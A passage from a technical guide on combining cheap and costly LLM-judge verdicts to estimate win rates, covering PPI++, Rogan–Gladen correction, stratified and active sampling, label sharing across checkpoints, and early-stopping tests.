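The best mix of costly and cheap verdicts follows from the variance formula. Let p be the price of a costly verdict, and q the price of adding one more example, including the model's response and the reward model's score. Every example costs q and the n costly verdicts cost p each, so the budget is pn + qN. The variance can be rewritten as

s² × ((1 − r²)/n + r²/N)

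More costly verdicts shrink the first term and more examples shrink the second. In the best mix, an extra dollar reduces the variance equally whichever way the researcher spends it:

(1 − r²)/(pn²) = r²/(qN²)

Rearranging gives the number of examples per costly verdict:

N/n = √(r²/(1 − r²) × p/q)

If this comes to 1 or less, the costly judge should assess every example.

| Price of a costly verdict relative to one more example (p/q) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
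|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (judge them all) | 1 (judge them all) | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 9.8 | 20.6 |

With the earlier prices of $0.012 for a verdict and $0.01 for a response, p/q is 1.2. At r = 0.6 the formula gives 0.8, so the researcher may as well have the costly judge assess every example. A reasoning judge at $0.066 per verdict raises the formula's result to 1.9, which means judging about half the examples.

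The running example has 7.8 examples for each costly verdict. At r = 0.6, that mix is best when a costly verdict costs about 109 times as much as another example, or $1.09 here, which is closer to the price of a human label than of an LLM verdict. Even at a price ratio of 100, the best mix costs only about 27% less than reaching the same precision with costly verdicts alone, and no price ratio can raise the saving above r², or 36%.

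If the 1,000 responses already exist, perhaps because the researcher generated them for the reward model, each additional cheap verdict costs almost nothing. The researcher should therefore get cheap verdicts on all 1,000 and spend the whole budget on costly ones.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues also prove a stricter limit for judges that are weaker than the model under test. If the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds, then r² can't exceed one-half. Even an unlimited number of cheap verdicts can then at most double the effective number of costly labels.

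Agreement counts the successes and failures that the judge labels correctly, while the model's score counts all its successes, including those the judge labels as failures. If agreement is no higher than the score, the correctly labelled failures can't outnumber the mislabelled successes, so at least half of the judge's failure labels are wrong. When the correlation is positive, r² can't exceed the share of failure labels that are correct, so it can't exceed one-half.

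The result applies most naturally to tests with right and wrong answers, where a new model may well be more accurate than its judge. Dorner and colleagues also show that the limit doubles to a factor of four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model.

Win rates often don't meet the condition. The model's "score" here is its win rate, which depends on its opponent as well as its own ability. Two evenly matched models each have a win rate of 50%, and any useful judge agrees with the labels more often than that. In such cases the factor-of-two limit doesn't apply, so 128 costly verdicts can be as informative as 436 at r = 0.9. The general limit of 1/(1 − r²) still holds.

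The stricter limit does apply to lopsided comparisons. If A beats the reference 90% of the time and the cheap judge agrees with the costly one 85% of the time, the 128 costly verdicts can be worth at most 256. The same limit applies to a model that wins only 10% of the time, because swapping the names of the two models changes neither the agreement nor the correlation.

Gains above a factor of two have been rare, even where the theorem allows them. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor for six models on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the cheap judge and experts supplying the labels. It came close to two for some models but never reached it. On MMLU, it exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those judges are now old, and a better one could raise the factor. Dorner and colleagues also expect larger gains on tasks that are much easier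 to judge than to perform, or tasks with plenty of data to train a specialised judge.

### Inverting the judge's error rates

An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from medical testing. It estimates how often the cheap judge is right on each kind of prompt, then works backwards from the observed win rate to the true one. Two error rates describe the judge:

- sensitivity, the share of the costly judge's wins that the reward model also counts as wins (57 of 74, or 77%)
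- specificity, the share of the costly judge's losses that the reward model also counts as losses (45 of 54, or 83%)

The reward model's win rate on the other 872 examples is 51.0%, so the estimate for A is

(cheap win rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.510 + 0.833 − 1) / (0.770 + 0.833 − 1) = 56.9%

This is close to the PPI++ estimate, but its standard error is about 6.5 points, which is worse than the 4.4 points from the 128 costly verdicts alone. The standard error is larger because dividing by the denominator, Youden's J (0.60 here), magnifies the errors in all three estimated rates. For a judge close to guessing, J is close to zero and the estimate becomes useless. PPI++ works better with a poor judge because its weight shrinks towards zero, leaving the win rate from the costly verdicts.

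Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples even plain PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) and work out when it beats using the labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even with unlimited cheap verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Arena comparisons involving Alpaca-13B met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval.

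Their main argument for the older method is that it still works when the labelled examples have a different win rate from the rest, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and the model's true win rate is 75% on the labelled examples but 50% on the others. On the labelled examples, the judge's two kinds of error cancel, so the judge also gives a win rate of 75% and PPI makes no correction. On the others, the judge gives a win rate of 60%. Plain PPI therefore gives 60%, whereas Rogan–Gladen gives the true rate, (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 50%.

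This can happen if the labels come from an older project or if someone picks the labelled examples by hand. Drawing the 128 at random from the 1,000 prevents it and is much easier than checking that two collections have the same error rates.

### Coverage and width on Arena votes

Chen and colleagues first compared the methods in simulations with 2,000 examples, of which about 20, 100 or 200 had true labels. The judges had sensitivity and specificity between 60% and 80%. Raw win rates usually missed the true value. The corrected methods had roughly the right coverage, and PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from plain PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

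They then used human votes from three Arena pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model. Each pairing had between 414 and 494 votes. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 acted as cheap judges, and a random 10% of the votes in each pairing (about 41 to 49) served as labels. The researchers repeated the random split 1,000 times and recorded how often each 90% interval contained the win rate calculated from all the votes.

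| Method | Coverage (target 90%) | Average width of the 90% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | from 0% to nearly 100% | not a valid interval |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76 to 96 |
| PPI | slightly above 90% | 35 to 44 |
| PPI++ | close to 90% | 27 to 30 |

PPI++ is clearly the best of these corrections, but using the cheap verdicts may not have helped. At a win rate near 50%, the ordinary formula gives a 90% interval about 23 to 26 points wide from 41 to 49 human votes alone, slightly narrower than the PPI++ intervals. These judges agreed poorly with the voters, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. At best, their verdicts would improve the estimate as much as adding about a quarter more human votes, and with so few votes, errors in estimating the weight and the variance could cancel that gain.

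### How few labels are enough?

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) focuses on these small samples. It introduces evalstats, a free Python package that applies PPI++ corrections to averages, confidence intervals and nine common statistical tests. It uses human labels as the standard, but the same calculations apply when the labels come from a costly judge. Arawjo lists win rates among the metrics still to add, although the package can already handle a win rate against a common reference, because that is an average of wins and losses.

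With few labels, the correlation and the weight are both hard to estimate. If the true correlation is 0.6, 15 labels could easily give an estimate from 0.1 to 0.85, while 128 labels would usually give one between 0.5 and 0.7. The package therefore adjusts the estimated weight to allow for its uncertainty, and the adjustment shrinks as the number of labels grows. The package does not report corrected results from fewer than 15 labels, and Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 for each model.

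In simulations with different kinds of scores and biased judges, the corrected tests found nonexistent differences about 5% of the time, as they should. Tests on raw judge scores made this error much more often, even when the judge agreed closely with people. In one simulation with win-or-lose scores and a kappa of 0.81, their false-positive rate was about 37%.

Arawjo also gives thresholds for deciding whether a cheap judge is worth including:

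| Squared correlation (r²) | Agreement near a 50% win rate | Arawjo's finding |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | below about 72% | not worth using |
| 0.4 | about 82% | labels worth about 1.5 times as many |
| 0.6 | about 89% | labels worth about 2.3 times as many |

The running example has an r² of 0.36, just under the recommended minimum of 0.4. These multipliers assume many more cheap verdicts than labels. A modest multiplier may not justify the effort. With 30 human labels, 300 judge scores and an r² of 0.4, the gain is equivalent to only about 17 more human labels.

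In one demonstration, six LLM judges scored 860 student essays on four topics. Trained raters had found no significant difference between the topics (p = 0.47), but a test on the judges' average scores found a highly significant one (p = 0.0002). The judges' agreement with the raters looked respectable, with a weighted kappa of 0.66 on the 30 essays per topic whose human scores served as labels. After the correction, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random choices of labelled essays, the corrected analysis produced a false finding 3.7% of the time. The rate was the same using only the 30 human scores per topic, so adding the judges' scores did not reduce false findings. It did increase power in simulations comparing three groups, where the corrected tests detected real differences about 9 percentage points more often than tests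 on the labels alone.

A different problem is that perfect agreement on a small sample can make the standard error too small. If the reward model matched the costly judge on all 128 examples, PPI++ would give a standard error of 1.6 points, as if the costly judge had assessed all 1,000. But the Wilson interval for the disagreement rate would still extend to 2.9%. If the two disagreed that often and every disagreement favoured the same model, the estimate would be nearly three points off. Arawjo suggests adding two invented examples to the labelled set, one with an error in each direction, and disclosing this.

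The labelled examples must also not be used to build or choose the cheap judge. If a researcher rewrites its instructions until it agrees with the 128 costly verdicts, or tries ten reward models and keeps the one that agrees best, the gap between the two judges will be smaller on those examples than on the rest. Arawjo recommends setting aside separate examples for this work, and counts even informal tweaks to the instructions as contamination.

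### Sharing labels between models

The costly labels for one model can't be reused for another, so a researcher with 50 checkpoints needs 128 costly verdicts on each, or 6,400 in total. Measuring the reward model's bias once and applying the same correction to every checkpoint is safe only if the bias is the same for all of them, and training against a reward model can change the bias.

Fiedler examined this shortcut for Rogan–Gladen, which seems suited to reuse because it needs only the judge's error rates. If those rates differ between two models, sharing them biases the comparison, and dividing by J magnifies the bias. Fiedler shows that PPI++ has the same problem, because it becomes Rogan–Gladen when it reuses one model's labels for another and assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both.

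The table adds corrected estimates and a second subject to Fiedler's comparison of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, again with Mistral Large as the judge. Each figure is Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in points, with its 95% interval.

| Method | Maths (true gap 0.3) | Biology (true gap 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
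| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

Correcting with shared labels made both comparisons worse than leaving them uncorrected. In biology, the gap in J between Gemma (0.09) and Qwen (0.38) was a clear warning. In maths, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for their difference included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a confident lead for the wrong model. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, but says a small difference is necessary, not sufficient, for sharing labels.

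PPI++ with separate labels did much better, though its biology interval narrowly missed the true gap. With a judge this poor, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled questions, so an unlucky set of them could explain the miss.

A researcher can estimate the PPI++ weight λ from earlier checkpoints and use it for the next one, because PPI++ is unbiased for any weight chosen independently of the current labels. The correction itself must still come from the new checkpoint's own 128 verdicts. If the weight is out of date, the interval will be wider than necessary but still valid. The researcher can also replace the reward model without buying new judge verdicts by running the new model on the same examples.

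### Reaching human preference

The combined estimate of 57.5% for method A measures the costly judge's preference. If that judge rates A five points higher than people do, the estimate will overstate human preference for A by five points, and the narrower interval will make it look more trustworthy than it is.

To estimate human preference, the researcher needs people to compare the responses on a random subset, and can use the LLM's verdicts as the cheap signal. An LLM judge that was too expensive for that role before may be suitable here, because human labels cost much more than its verdicts. The correction can use both the LLM's verdicts and the reward model's scores, each with its own weight.

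Disagreement between people limits how much combining the samples can help. The judge described earlier always picks the popular response but matches a single person's vote only 70% of the time. If each model is the popular choice on half the prompts, r is 0.4, and combining 128 votes with 1,000 of this judge's verdicts gives an estimate only about as precise as one from 149 votes alone.

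## Can chosen examples or early stopping reduce the number of costly verdicts?

For the combined estimate, the researcher decides beforehand to send 128 examples to the costly judge and draws them at random. With reward-model scores for all 1,000 examples, the researcher can choose the 128 more carefully. A clear early lead may also allow stopping before the 128th verdict.

### Sampling from groups

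Stratified sampling divides the examples into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. The researcher then weights each group's result by its share of all the examples:

win rate = sum of (group's share of all examples × win rate in the group's sample)

Stratifying the sample by category prevents it from containing, by chance, too many examples of a kind that suits the model. The benefit depends on how much the win rate differs between categories. If a model wins 50% of the time in half the categories and 70% in the other half, stratifying 128 verdicts adds only as much precision as about six extra verdicts would.

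The cheap judge's verdict usually separates wins from losses better than a category does. In the earlier results for method A, the costly judge preferred A on 86.4% of the prompts where the reward model picked A, and on 27.4% of the others. The reward model picked A on 51.1% of all 1,000 prompts, so the weighted win rate is

51.1% × 86.4% + 48.9% × 27.4% = 57.5%

This gives the same estimate and standard error (3.6 points) as PPI++. The two methods are algebraically identical when the cheap signal is only a win or a loss, so using both would not improve the estimate.

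The researcher can also sample some groups more heavily than others. The error is smallest under a rule called Neyman allocation:

verdicts for group h = n × N_h × σ_h / (sum of N × σ over all groups)

N_h is the number of examples in group h, and σ_h is the standard deviation of the group's costly verdicts, which is √(p(1 − p)) for wins and losses. For method A, the two standard deviations are 0.34 and 0.45, so the rule assigns 57 verdicts to the first group and 71 to the second. Sampling in proportion to size would assign 65 and 63, with the same error of 3.6 points.

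Neyman allocation helps more when the verdicts in one group are nearly unanimous. Suppose the reward model gives the two responses similar scores on 500 prompts and scores A much higher on the other 500. The researcher expects A to win 50% of the first group and 98% of the second. The standard deviations are then 0.5 and 0.14, so the rule assigns 100 verdicts to the close group and 28 to the clear one. The table shows the standard error if A wins 98% of the clear group, as expected, and if it wins only 70%.

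| A's true win rate in the clear group | Simple random sample (points) | Proportional, 64 and 64 | Neyman, 100 and 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 3.9 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 4.3 | 5.0 |

Proportional sampling is never much worse than simple random sampling, but unequal sampling can be if the researcher trusts the reward model too much.

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, applied PPI++ separately within each group. The σ in the allocation formula then measures only the part of the costly verdict that the cheap score fails to predict, and they estimated it from the cheap judge's confidence. They split each of three datasets into ten groups by the cheap judge's score and used human labels as the costly verdicts. Compared with using human labels alone, PPI++ with stratifying at best narrowed the interval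 by 20% on summaries, 30% on question answering and 35% on galaxy images, up from 10%, 20% and 25% without stratifying.

They also report that 300 labels on the summaries, combined with the cheap judge, gave about as narrow an interval as 600 labels would without it. The cheap judge would have to narrow the 300-label interval by 29% to do that, so the 20% figure and the doubling can't both describe the same sample size.

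A later test suggests that most of the gain comes from the grouping. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used three collections of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems, and labelled a quarter of the items in its main tests. After proportional sampling from ten score groups, the best fixed PPI-type correction lowered the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Unequal sampling did better on some datasets but increased the error on others, where human labels varied widely among items with confident automatic scores.

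They also used part of the budget on a pilot sample to learn how to allocate verdicts among the groups. A cautious version of this method beat the score-based procedure for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight preference tests. Its 95% intervals on the question-answering data contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. They advise starting with proportional sampling and a weighted average of the labels, which for 128 verdicts and ten groups means about 13 verdicts per group.

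Unequal sampling is most promising when the cheap judge is much better at judging some kinds of examples than others. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) also identifies this condition.

### Selecting only clear differences

Skipping prompts on which the two responses are nearly the same can distort the win rate. Suppose the responses plainly differ on 300 of 1,000 prompts, and model A wins 70% of those. On the other 700, each model wins half the time. A's true win rate is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 50% = 56%, but judging only the 300 would give 70%.

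If all 128 examples come from the 300, A will win about 90 of them. The Wilson interval then runs from 62% to 78% and excludes the true rate. The sample may even show the wrong model ahead. If A won only 40% of the other 700 prompts, its true win rate would be 49%, but it would still win about 90 of the 128 examples.

Weights can undo the bias, provided that every prompt has some chance of selection. Suppose the researcher draws 90 of the 300 prompts and 38 of the 700. A wins about 63 + 19 = 82 of the 128, or 64%. Each prompt in the first group had a 30% chance of selection, so it stands for 1/0.3 = 3.3 prompts. Each prompt in the second had a 5.4% chance and stands for 18.4. The weighted win rate is

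(63 × 3.33 + 19 × 18.4) / 1,000 = 56%

Inverse-probability weighting removes the bias, but in this example the standard error rises to 5.9 points, from 4.4 for a simple random sample, because 38 verdicts have to represent 700 prompts. Concentrating on clear differences therefore still isn't a good idea.

### Sending doubtful examples to the costly judge

A better reason to select an example is that the cheap judge may well be wrong about it. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how often the costly judge should see each example. The cheap judge scores everything, and the costly judge sees example x with probability π(x). If the costly judge doesn't see it, the example contributes its cheap score to the average. Otherwise it contributes

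cheap score + (costly verdict − cheap score) / π(x)

Suppose the cheap judge gives A a 90% chance of winning, the costly judge would call it a loss (0), and π is 20%. The example contributes 0.9 four times in five and 0.9 − 0.9/0.2 = −3.6 one time in five. The average is 0, which matches the costly verdict, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the cheap score is.

The best π(x) is proportional to the square root of the cheap judge's expected squared error on that example, u(x). As long as no probability comes out above 1, it is

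π(x) = √((c/C) × u(x) / (V − average u))

where c and C are the prices of a cheap and a costly verdict, and V is the variance of the costly verdicts. The probability is capped at 1, and with a cap the constant in front of √u(x) needs a numerical search. For a reward model, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability g that A wins. If those probabilities are accurate, u = g(1 − g).

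For example, suppose a costly verdict costs ten times as much as a cheap one, and each model wins half the time. The reward model gives its predicted winner a 95% probability on half the prompts (u = 0.0475) and a 70% probability on the other half (u = 0.21).

| Policy | Chance on easy prompts | Chance on hard prompts | Cost for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly judge sees everything | 100% | 100% | 100% |
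| Same chance for every prompt | 33% | 33% | 88% |
| Chance depends on u | 20% | 42% | 80% |

In this example, more than half of the saving comes from having a cheap judge at all.

In one experiment that closely matches the pairing of a cheap and a costly LLM judge, they estimated the win rate of GPT-4 against Claude 2.1 on 1,073 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The majority of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash verdicts, five in each response order, served as the costly judge's verdict. The cheap judge was Gemma 3 4B, a small model they had trained on comparisons between other models to predict Gemini's choice.

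Active selection reached a typical error of five points with about 40% of the budget that Gemini alone would have needed. But selecting examples with a constant probability did nearly as well. Active selection had a much clearer advantage on a subset of only the examples where Gemma was most or least certain, but Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that they built this subset to favour it.

Their savings relied on settings learned from other pairs of models. When they had no such data, they gave the costly judge the first 200 examples to estimate the settings, which is more than the budget in the running example. A researcher with 50 checkpoints could learn these settings from earlier checkpoints, as with the PPI++ weight.

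Active selection gains little in several other situations. With win-or-lose verdicts, u can't exceed 0.25 when g is accurate, so examples differ less in how much they need checking than with an open-ended score. On question answering and on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, active selection did about as well as a constant probability. On the Seahorse summaries, the cheap judge was so weak that even perfect knowledge of its errors brought only a small gain. Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive weights for choosing which prompts to use, but leave testing them to future work.

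Confident mistakes by the cheap judge are the main danger. If an example has a 2% chance of selection and the cheap judge turns out to be completely wrong about it, the correction is 1/0.02 = 50 wins, which moves the win rate on 1,000 examples by five points. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) warn in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* that inaccurate uncertainty estimates can make active selection worse than a uniform random sample. They propose mixing the two, with more uniform sampling when the estimates are poor.

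Liu, Zou and colleagues adapted this robust method to their question-answering data. The method beat uniform sampling within the same workflow for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat proportional sampling from score groups for only four. Proportional sampling is simpler and therefore looks like the better choice for a budget of 128 verdicts.

### Choosing which models to compare

When there are many models, the researcher can also choose which pairs to judge. A researcher looking for the best of 50 checkpoints has little reason to keep judging the obviously weak ones. But strong checkpoints will then be compared mostly with other strong ones, and their raw win rates will look too low. Bradley–Terry scores adjust for the strength of opponents, but only as far as the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences.

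Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* by combining inverse-probability weights with a PPI correction. They tested the method, PP-Rank, on ten models' stored responses to real prompts. A reward model stood in for the human voters, and an average of ten LLM judges' scores served as the cheap verdict. Each trial had 10,000 simulated votes and 30,000 prompts with only cheap verdicts. They compared a random pair of models 10% of the time and a pair from the current top five otherwise.

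They calculated 90% intervals for the gap between every two models' scores and recorded the coverage of the worst one.

| Method | Lowest coverage (target 90%) |
|---|---|
| Votes without weights | 40% |
| Votes with inverse-probability weights | 88% |
| PPI++ without weights | 0% |
| PP-Rank | 88% |

PP-Rank's mean squared error was 36% lower than that of the weighted votes alone. In a separate test, weighted votes established which of the ten models was best in 38% of trials with randomly chosen pairs, and in 52% when the votes concentrated on pairs that could still settle the question. Adding the cheap verdicts raised this to 74%.

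A good cheap judge also reduces how often the platform has to compare pairs that are expensive to run. In a fully simulated test, this cut the cost of running the models by 53% with a perfect judge, 14% with an equal mix of a perfect and a poor judge, and almost nothing with the poor judge. Sargent and colleagues prove that if human preferences are noisy, letting any pair's chance of selection shrink to zero makes its win rate harder to estimate, even with a judge's help.

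### Checking the result after every 32 verdicts

Suppose a researcher buys verdicts in batches of 32, runs the ordinary 5% test after each batch, and stops as soon as the result is significant. If the models are equally good, each check gives chance another opportunity to produce a winner. The exact binomial probabilities, with no ties, are:

| Verdicts so far | Wins needed for significance | Chance of a false positive by this point |
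|---|---|---|
| 32 | 22 | 5.0% |
| 64 | 40 | 9.1% |
| 96 | 58 | 11.4% |
| 128 | 76 | 12.8% |

A single test at 128 verdicts would give a false positive 4.2% of the time, so checking along the way triples the rate. Unplanned checks also raise it. If a researcher narrowly misses significance at 128, then collects 128 more verdicts and tests again, the rate rises to about 8%.

### Tests that allow early stopping

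Group-sequential tests use stricter thresholds to keep the false-positive rate over all the planned checks at 5%. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends them for model evaluation and uses Pocock's version, which requires the same number of standard errors at every check. With four checks, that number is 2.36 instead of 1.96. The O'Brien–Fleming version is very strict at first and relaxes later. With batches of 32, a model passes a check if its wins exceed half the comparisons so far by at least 12.

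Both versions need the number of checks in advance. An anytime-valid test doesn't: its false-positive rate stays below 5% whenever the researcher chooses to stop. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) notes that "testing by betting" produces such tests. A simple version works like this:

1. Start with $1, half in an account that bets on A and half in an account that bets on B.
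2. Before each verdict, stake 20% of each account at even odds.
3. Declare a winner if the total ever reaches $20.

If the models are equally good, the bets are fair and the expected total stays at $1. The chance that the total ever reaches $20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, however often the researcher checks it. A tie can leave both accounts unchanged. This is the same as scoring it as half a win, as *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) does in a similar test.

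| | Ordinary test | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins needed at 32 | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Wins needed at 64 | 40 | 42 | 44 | 45 |
| Wins needed at 96 | 58 | 60 | 60 | 62 |
| Wins needed at 128 | 76 | 78 | 76 | 80 |
| False positives over all four checks | 12.8% | about 5% | about 5% | under 5% |
| Maximum verdicts for 80% power at a 60% win rate | 194 (one check only) | about 233 | about 199 | about 260 |

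The last row shows how much larger the maximum sample must be to allow early stopping. Compared with a single test, Pocock's test needs about 20% more verdicts, O'Brien–Fleming's only 2% to 3% more, and the betting test about a third more, even with a stake that suits a 60% win rate. But many comparisons end early. At a true win rate of 65% and a limit of 128, Pocock's test uses about 80 verdicts on average and O'Brien–Fleming's about 95. Pocock's power is slightly lower, at about 88% instead of 92%.

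O'Brien–Fleming is a strong choice for a researcher who wants to check 128 verdicts in batches, because its final threshold is the same as the ordinary test's, so the extra checks don't reduce its power. The examples must be in random order so that the first 32 are representative.

Early stopping also exaggerates the winner's lead. A comparison that stops after 32 verdicts under Pocock's rule shows a win rate of at least 72%, whatever the true rate is. If the size of the lead matters, the researcher should continue to the full sample.

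Arviv and colleagues report larger savings than these, but for a different purpose. Using results for 206 vision-language models, they stopped each evaluation once the score's margin of error fell to 2.5 points, which cut the cost of the full set of benchmarks by 80%. A win rate near 50% needs more than 1,500 examples to reach that margin, so a researcher who can afford only 128 would never reach the stopping point.

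Close comparisons gain the least from early stopping. According to *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, such comparisons may need almost the full set of examples. The stricter thresholds can also leave more of them undecided. When Kotawala switched to an anytime-valid test, three more of the 40 pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard tests became unresolved, as did one more of the nine neighbouring pairs on MMLU-Pro. A comparison between two checkpoints with a true head-to-head win rate of 52% would nearly always use all 128 verdicts under any of the three valid tests, and would usually end without a winner.
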